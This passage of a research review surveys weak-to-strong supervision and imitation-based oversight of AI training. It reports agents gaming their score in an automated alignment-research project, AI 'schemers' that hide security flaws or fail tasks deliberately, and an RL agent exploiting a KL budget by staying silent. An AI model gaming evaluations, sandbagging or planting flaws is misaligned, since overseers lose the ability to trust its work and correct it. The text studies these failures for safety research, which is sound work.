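The poor results on preferences between chat replies were partly due to the method. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the labeller and one with 4 billion as the learner. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97.

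One of the agents' methods, which achieved a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the labeller is to be wrong about each example. The estimate uses the labeller's confidence, the strong model's prediction and whether the two agree. The method then trains the learner on corrected labels. It resembles Zhang and Chaudhuri's difference classifier, but has no expert labels to train on.

Not all the methods worked in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that the best method reached 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second best reached 0.75 on maths but made the results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues think they may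 have extracted the model's own judgements poorly, since they tried only one simple way of doing so.

One reason to discount the 0.97 is that correct labels helped the agents choose between methods. The agents never saw these labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. No such score would exist for a task that people could not check. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, such as running a program to see whether it worked instead of learning to judge it from the weak labels. The researchers disqualified the entries in which they detected this.

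Predictable errors remain a problem. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which learners trained on weak labels still performed worse than those trained on correct labels. It also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels are especially harmful when the examples at deployment differ from those in training.

### Repairing bad demonstrations

Classification is easier to study than writing because each example has only a few possible labels. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied labellers that write whole answers. The tasks were school maths problems, database queries and general instructions, some of which the model should refuse. The labellers had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the learners had 7 or 70 billion.

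Learners that copied the weak labellers' answers did better than the labellers, but clearly worse than learners that copied correct answers. Developers often follow such training with preference training, in which a labeller compares pairs of the learner's answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Ye and colleagues used a common form, direct preference optimization (DPO). When a weak model also made the comparisons, DPO improved the learner little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

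They trace the failure to a setting that limits how far DPO may move the learner from its starting point. A loose limit lets the learner exploit mistakes in the comparisons, while a tight one keeps it from unlearning the errors it copied from the demonstrations. In one maths experiment, the learner's accuracy was 32% after a single round of DPO on all the comparisons, and 36% after a round on only the 15% in which the weak labeller was most confident.

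Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations. Each round runs as follows.

1. The algorithm splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a separate copy of the large model on each half.
2. Each copy answers the questions from the half it did not train on, so it cannot simply repeat an answer it has memorised.
3. The weak labeller compares each new answer with the one in the dataset.
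4. The algorithm replaces an old answer if the labeller prefers the new one. It changes at most 15% of the dataset per round and starts with the cases where the labeller is most confident.
5. The original large model trains from scratch on the repaired dataset, so it does not carry over errors from the previous round.

Suppose the learner's new answers would correct 60 wrong demonstrations and spoil 40 right ones, and the labeller picks the right answer 70% of the time. It then accepts 42 corrections and 12 bad replacements, so the dataset gains 30 correct answers. If the new answers would correct only 20 demonstrations and spoil 80, the same labeller would accept 14 corrections and 24 bad replacements, and the dataset would lose 10 correct answers. The method therefore depends on the learner already being better than its demonstrations, as well as on the labeller's judgement.

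Iterative label refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size that Ye and colleagues tested. The labeller's comparisons were essential. By the count above, replacing answers without comparing them should still have produced 20 more correct ones, but when Ye and colleagues tried this, the learner got worse on every task. They suggest that a model may deteriorate when it trains on its own unselected output.

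They repeated the experiment with people as the supervisors. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers to everyday instructions, and later 30 seconds to a minute to compare each answer with the model's. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped woodland, and another later replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. In each of two rounds, the workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence for over 20% of questions. The 70B learner again improved more with refinement than with DPO, as judged by GPT-4o.

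The workers' comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable even under time pressure, since the results resembled those from simulations with bad demonstrations and good comparisons. A person in a hurry can still recognise a good explanation of a random forest, but someone who does not understand the subject may prefer a fluent wrong answer even with more time.

### Fixed questions and the learner's own states

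Most of these experiments measure how much of a weak labeller's error a learner inherits. Unlike DAgger, they use a fixed set of examples, so the learner's mistakes do not affect which examples the labeller sees.

The chess labeller, for example, was given only positions from a database, so its accuracy on them does not show how good its advice would be in positions reached through the learner's own bad moves.

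Iterative label refinement comes a little closer to interactive imitation learning, because the weak labeller judges answers written by copies of the learner. But it judges only complete answers to fixed questions, so it never has to label what should come next in a half-finished solution that already contains a mistake.

According to research published in April 2026, a trusted weaker model's answers can also make a learner worse when they contradict the learner's preceding reasoning. This problem arises when the weaker model labels the learner's own text rather than fixed questions.

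### Scoring text by what a weak model learned

Ordinary on-policy distillation can lower a strong learner's accuracy to the level of the labeller whose probabilities it matches. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a labeller with 1.5 billion parameters that solved 51.3% of problems from the 2024 AIME, a US school mathematics competition. A learner with 7 billion parameters fell from 56.7% to about 50% when trained to match this labeller.

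Their method, Direct-OPD, uses two versions of the weak model, one from before and one from after a period of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. It scores each possible next token v, after the text s_t that the learner has written so far, by how much that training changed its probability:

r_t(v) = log π_after(v | s_t) − log π_before(v | s_t)

Training raises the learner's probability for tokens with positive scores and lowers it for tokens with negative scores. A penalty of strength α keeps the learner close to its own starting point.

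In the earlier example, the strong learner has written that 17 × 6 is 92. Suppose it gives "Wait" a probability of 40% as the next word and "So" 60%. The weak model gave "Wait" 5% before its reinforcement learning and 15% afterwards. Ordinary distillation would score "Wait" at log(0.15/0.40) = −0.98 and make the strong learner less likely to check its work. Direct-OPD scores it at log(0.15/0.05) = 1.10, because reinforcement learning had made the weak model more likely to check its work.

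The ideal result of this training has a simple form:

π_learner ∝ π_start · (π_after / π_before)^(1/α)

If the whole answer were this one word and α were 1, the learner would multiply its 40% for "Wait" by 3 and its 60% for "So" by 0.85/0.95. After rescaling to a total of 100%, "Wait" would have about 69%. The weak model gives "Wait" a low probability both before and after, so that low probability cancels out.

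The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved. The weak model had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 problems and from 24.0% to 37.5% on the 2025 problems.

| Learner | 2024, before | 2024, after Direct-OPD | 2025, before | 2025, after Direct-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

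The 7B and 4B learners were already better than the labeller, so a weaker model improved stronger ones. The competitions contain few problems, but all six comparisons go the same way. The method can also save computation. Feng and colleagues needed about 160 hours on 32 processors for 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on a 1.5B model, and about 320 hours on a 7B one. Passing the small model's improvement to the 7B learner took about four hours on eight processors and gave better results than training the 7B learner directly for the same number of steps.

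The learner inherits the effects of the weak model's training, including any bad ones. A mistake that the weak model made just as often before reinforcement learning as after it would cancel out. But if the training had made the mistake more common, for instance because the reward favoured confident answers, Direct-OPD would pass that change on to the stronger learner. In these experiments the reward came from checking final answers to maths problems, and few tasks outside maths and programming have such a reliable check.

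The scores can also be unreliable in states that the weak model would not reach. If both versions assign a very low probability to what the learner writes, a tiny difference between those probabilities can produce a large score that means little. Feng and colleagues found that a higher average score did not reliably go with higher accuracy, so they adjusted α during training to keep the learner from optimizing only for high scores.

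Training on more of each answer seems to make this worse. After 40 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.8% when Direct-OPD used the first 2,000 tokens of its answers and 45.6% when Direct-OPD used the first 6,000. Feng and colleagues think the later text was too unfamiliar to the two weak models for their scores to be useful. Training on the first 2,000 tokens also changed how the learner wrote far past that point, so it did not need the weak models' scores on the later text to improve there.

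## Arguments about using imitation to oversee AI training

Developers often train an AI system by letting it act and having people or another model score the results, which works only if the scorer can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. Imitation is a candidate because the overseer does the work, or the next piece of it, instead of judging it.

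### Avoiding a bad action without recognising it

Suppose an AI system hides a security flaw in a program it writes. A reviewer who scores the program has to find the flaw and may well miss it. If the system instead learns by copying programs that the reviewer wrote, it has no planted flaws to copy. Roger and Greenblatt (2024), in *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, call this the main advantage of imitating people. The overseer only has to avoid harmful actions, not recognise every one. (The "schemers" are AI systems that hide aims of their own.) The advantage applies more to deliberate harm than to accidents, since people also write insecure code by mistake and a system that copies them faithfully would too.

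Cohen and Hutter take the argument furthest in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that an advanced imitator should imitate people well, and that a system that gained control over all of humanity would be imitating them very poorly, since no person has ever done so. One of the six objections they answer, from David Krueger, is that "reach this goal by the best possible means" may be a simpler description of some human behaviour than "reach it as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first and go to extremes. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to fit everything people do, and that even very thorough human work looks nothing like an all-out plan to guarantee success.

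That reply assumes the imitator is accurate in its current situation. Roger and Greenblatt use an example to show when this assumption is safe. An AI has a billion tasks that each need a one-word answer. People label 10 million of them, a random 1%, and the AI trains on those labels. Training corrects the AI if it deliberately fails on a labelled task, so Roger and Greenblatt expect at most a few such failures among the 10 million. Because the sample is random, there should be at most a few hundred in the whole billion. They also assume that a small number of actions could not cause a catastrophe.

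The calculation does not hold for long answers because of covariate shift. If people write whole answers for the AI to copy, they never label the AI's own unfinished text, which the AI has to continue when it is used. This matters more if the AI might act differently on text it can tell is its own, because its good behaviour on human text would then be no evidence of how it behaves on its own text.

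### People continue the AI's text

Roger and Greenblatt therefore propose that people label the AI's own unfinished answers.

1. People write full answers to 0.5% of the tasks, and the AI trains on them.
2. The AI answers some new tasks by itself.
3. The developers cut each answer into chunks of about 200 words. A person writes the first chunk of an answer from scratch, then a continuation of the AI's first chunk, then a continuation of its first two chunks, and so on.
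4. The AI trains on the human chunks. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with the retrained AI until people have worked on 1% of the tasks.

Roger and Greenblatt estimate that this scheme would cost less than ten times as much as full human answers, but they report no trial of it. A 2,000-word answer has ten chunks. If people write only the next chunk each time, they write 2,000 words in total, as they would for one full answer, but read far more. If they have to finish the answer each time to know how the next chunk should go, they write 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 chunks, or 5.5 times as many. For a 4,000-word answer the ratio would be 10.5. The estimate looks reasonable for answers of a few thousand words and optimistic for much longer ones.

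In the comments, a reader, tjbai, asked how the scheme differed from DAgger. Greenblatt first replied that DAgger only corrects errors that people can recognise, while the scheme aimed for stronger guarantees. tjbai answered that DAgger has formal bounds on how errors accumulate, and that both methods address the same problem, a learner that leaves the states it was trained on. Greenblatt then agreed he had been wrong about DAgger and called the scheme a slight tweak of it. tjbai also identified a more resource-intensive version in the post, with a separate model for each word, as forward training. The post now acknowledges both connections.

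If Roger and Greenblatt's scheme is DAgger, the limit uT(ε + δ) applies to it. That limit is only on an average, so it doesn't rule out rare failures, and Roger and Greenblatt also warn that their scheme doesn't eliminate them.

### People as labellers

Using people as labellers in principle removes the gap between labeller and target expert. No other labeller is guaranteed to share the target expert's idea of what counts as harm. But people would have to label 10 million tasks to cover even 1% of a billion, and the robot studies suggest that people do worse when they continue someone else's attempt than when they do the task from the start.

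Discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the concern that people are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so their imitators would not be either. Facing a half-finished answer full of another system's mistakes is one such circumstance. This objection weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument less than it would weaken a general claim about human wisdom, because their argument requires only that almost nobody would choose the very worst outcomes. The argument provides much less reassurance about ordinary bad decisions.

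People also need to be able to write what the AI should copy. Current language models do much of their reasoning in readable text, but *How will we do SFT on models with opaque reasoning?* considers models that reason in a form people cannot read. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is behavioural cloning applied to a language model.) People could not write such reasoning for a model to copy. They could still label the visible answer, but the reasoning behind it would be unsupervised.

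A different problem arises when the learner cannot do the task the way the person does it. Christiano's *Against mimicry* first grants that an AI "copycat" has the simple advantage that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It then imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, with the pile collapsing in the other 5% of trials. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. It therefore imitates the person most closely by failing every time, which matches the person's behaviour in 5% of trials, whereas stacking slowly never matches because the person never does it.

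His *Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests that the person should do the task in a way the robot can copy, such as stacking slowly. A third system, the evaluator, watches both and guesses which is which. Each tries to pass for the other, but the person always completes the task, so the robot no longer has an incentive to fail. The method also restricts the robot to what both can do in the same way. For example, a robot that can only crawl learns nothing from a person who can only walk, even though both can move.

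### A weaker trusted system

A trusted system is one that its developers judge unlikely to cause harm on purpose, usually because it is too weak to do so. It need not be competent. Such a system can label every state of every answer at little cost, including those no person has time to read. Its label error, δ, may be high, but many of its disagreements with a person will be clumsy mistakes rather than dangerous ones.

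It is less clear why anyone would train a stronger system on a weaker trusted model's labels instead of having the weaker model do the work itself. Roger and Greenblatt say they don't know whether there are tasks for which imitation is good enough but a weaker trusted model is not. One possible reason is that learners can outperform weak labellers, as Burns and colleagues found, but they do so by departing from the labels, and the safety argument relies on them following the labels. Each departure could be an improvement or something that imitation was supposed to prevent, and overseers can't tell which from the labels alone.

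The trusted system may also write and reason differently from the learner. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that training a model on another model's text often makes it substantially less capable. The tentative explanation is that the model has to reason in an unfamiliar style that it uses badly. A little training to restore the old style, on data unrelated to the test tasks, recovered most of the lost capability. An overseer would need to check that this retraining didn't bring back the behaviour that the trusted labels had removed.

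Huang, Yang and colleagues, in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, avoid the mismatch by having the teacher and the learner take turns writing each piece of reasoning. This improved the result on the programming test LCB-Pro by 11.25%, while training on the teacher's text alone lowered it by 3.25%. If the teacher were a trusted system, taking turns would remove some of the protection, because the learner would be copying some of its own text.

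### People with assistants

A labeller can do better with help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes that an expert use copies of the learner as assistants, a method called iterated amplification. To compare two plans for a transit system, a person might have one copy estimate the costs, another work out which passengers would benefit and a third look for risks. The person then weighs the answers, and the learner is trained to reach the same conclusion in one step. This training makes the learner a better assistant for the next round.

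Their implementation ran four processes at the same time:

1. The expert, H, answers a question by asking a series of smaller ones, which the current learner, X, answers. The program records every decision H makes.
2. A second network, H′, learns to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on those questions and answers.

As X improves, its answers differ from those H′ was trained on earlier, so step 1 keeps collecting the decisions H makes when working with the latest X. DAgger collects new labels in every round for the same reason.

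In one of the five test tasks, X must find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items is repeated several times. To find where item 3 is after eight shuffles, H asks X where it is after four. If the answer is 51, H asks where item 51 would be after four shuffles. So H can produce labels for eight shuffles once X can handle four.

| Question | Calls to H |
|---|---|
| Where is an item after many repeated shuffles? | 7,000 |
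| What is the value of one variable in a chain of definitions? | 6,000 |
| Which label belongs to the group containing this item? | 20,000 |
| How far apart are two points in a network? | 24,000 |
| What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

The learners solved these tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with learners trained directly on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. Direct training required tens of millions of correct answers. H made far fewer decisions because splitting a question is much easier to learn than answering it.

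In every task, H was a hand-written program, so the experiment provides no evidence that people can split up real problems. Christiano and colleagues reply that the method doesn't need an efficient division of labour. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still useful labels. They also point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, even though their members have conflicting interests.

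Errors can also build up. If X is right 99% of the time about four shuffles, H gets both halves of an eight-shuffle question right only about 98% of the time, and X then has to imitate those answers. An assistant that developers don't trust might make some of the errors deliberately. Roger and Greenblatt expect the rate of deliberate failures to rise with each round of amplification, and warn that rare, serious ones could spread.

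*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which, as an added safeguard, the assisted human also inspects the model whenever it changes. Another option is to use only weak assistants. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combines several weak language models token by token and reports that their joint labels train a stronger model better. This avoids relying on the learner, but it can add only as much skill as the weak models collectively have.

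The toy tasks also leave out the states that matter most when imitation is used for oversight. X answered whole questions, and H never had to continue a half-finished answer that X had already got wrong. The earlier guarantee would apply only if an assisted person continued such answers.

### Asking for help when uncertain

DAgger's theory assumes that training can always start another episode, and a learner may make many mistakes before it performs well. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study an imitator that gets only one continuous run and hands a decision to the person it imitates when it isn't sure what they would do.

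The imitator starts with a large set of models of the person and updates their probabilities as it watches the person act. At each step, it considers only the models that are still plausible:

P(imitator takes action a) = the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to a

P(imitator asks) = 1 − the sum of those probabilities over all actions

Suppose two models of a driver remain plausible. At a junction, one assigns 70% to turning left and 30% to turning right, and the other assigns 50% to each. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks the driver the remaining 20% of the time. At the edge of the lane, one model assigns 100% to steering right and the other assigns 100% to going straight. The lower probability is then zero for both actions, so the imitator always asks.

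A model counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of all the models that are at least as likely. If the imitator initially gives the true model probability w, that model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that asking becomes rarer over time, and that an event which would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge also remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. The bound on asking is

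E[ Σ_t P(ask at step t)³ ] ≤ (number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³

With two actions, w = 0.001, and α = 0.00001, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹⁹. So the proof shows that constant asking must eventually stop, but gives no useful estimate of when.

The results were much better in a toy example. The imitator had to learn how a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible models. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it asked the agent an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

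The guarantee holds only if the imitator's set of models includes the true model of the person, which is unrealistic for a real person. Choosing α also requires an estimate of w, and the paper gives no general way to estimate it. The results about unlikely events assume that the person behaves the same way whether the earlier actions were their own or the imitator's. The studies of people taking over from robots give reason to doubt this.

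Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that the algorithm could learn without danger present, both the rate of asking and the shortfall in performance can approach zero.

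### The labeller's level as a ceiling

Even a perfect imitator of a person cannot be relied on to do what no person can, which Roger and Greenblatt accept as the main drawback of their scheme. Unlike reinforcement learning, human imitation cannot pick out the reasoning strategies that work best for an AI or discover new ones. As an example, they cite GPT-4, which was much worse at agent tasks before reinforcement learning.

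Their partial replies are that some work needs only human-level skill, that amplification can raise the level of the labels, and that people have underestimated imitation before. They write that before GPT-2, most people interested in general AI expected it to come from reinforcement learning, but the models of mid-2024 got most of their intelligence from imitating human text. They were already unsure how long imitation would remain the main source.

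Another possibility is to use reinforcement learning for performance and imitation as a restraint. The agent earns reward for good results and pays a penalty for moving away from an imitator of people. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal result of such training:

π_agent ∝ π_imitator · exp(reward/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. An action the imitator never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. But suppose the imitator takes an action with probability 0.1%, the action's reward is 1, all other actions have reward 0, and β is 0.1. The exponential multiplies the action's weight by about 22,000, so the agent takes it about 96% of the time.

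### Why staying close to an imitator is not enough

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this restraint could fail for a very capable agent, even if the people being imitated are completely trustworthy. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out actions that people would never take, so it assigns those actions some probability. The agent can then seek out those with high reward.

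This is mathematically possible because an agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the person. Suppose a person never takes some action, while the imitator and the agent behave identically and each take it 1% of the time. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite because the person never takes that action.

More human data helps less than one might expect. Cohen and colleagues prove that after an unprecedented event, some policy can get nearly the highest possible reward with only a limited KL divergence from an idealised imitator. The limit depends on how complicated the reward and the event are to describe. Extra data reduces the number of simple events that are still new, but only extremely slowly.

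They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model trained to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive, and a fixed budget limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

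With a budget of 20, the agent learned to stay silent, and the student stayed silent too. The first few silences used much of the agent's budget, but after that Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. With a budget of 10, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model's over those of the agent with a budget of 20 in 89% of cases, and over those of the agent with a budget of 10 in 85%.

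A budget of 10 lets the agent adopt any pattern that the imitator would produce in about one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep saying nothing to a student, so the agent's behavior probably differed more from real teachers' than from Mixtral's. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. The theory concerns patterns that are simple because they earn a high reward, whereas silence was simple for another reason and did no real harm.

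This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's claim that imitation is probably safe, because an imitator acting alone would very rarely fall into such a pattern, whereas reinforcement learning searches for it.

The proposed remedy is to keep the agent close to the imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model of the person remains plausible, that imitator gives every action at most the probability the person would give it, and so gives zero probability to actions the person would never take. A limit on the distance from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on the distance from the person. But nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator. An ensemble of models might approximate it, though Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because its members might all overlook the same possibility. The agent would also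 sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and would give up some of its potential. They describe the likely result as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

People would still need to label the agent's own text, because an imitator used as a restraint has to evaluate that text, which may look much less human than anything the imitator would write. Roger and Greenblatt expect that people would then have to continue the agent's text in much shorter chunks, which could make the labels more expensive. A weaker trusted model could serve as the restraint instead, but it would reduce performance more, because it would also penalise good work that it could not have produced.
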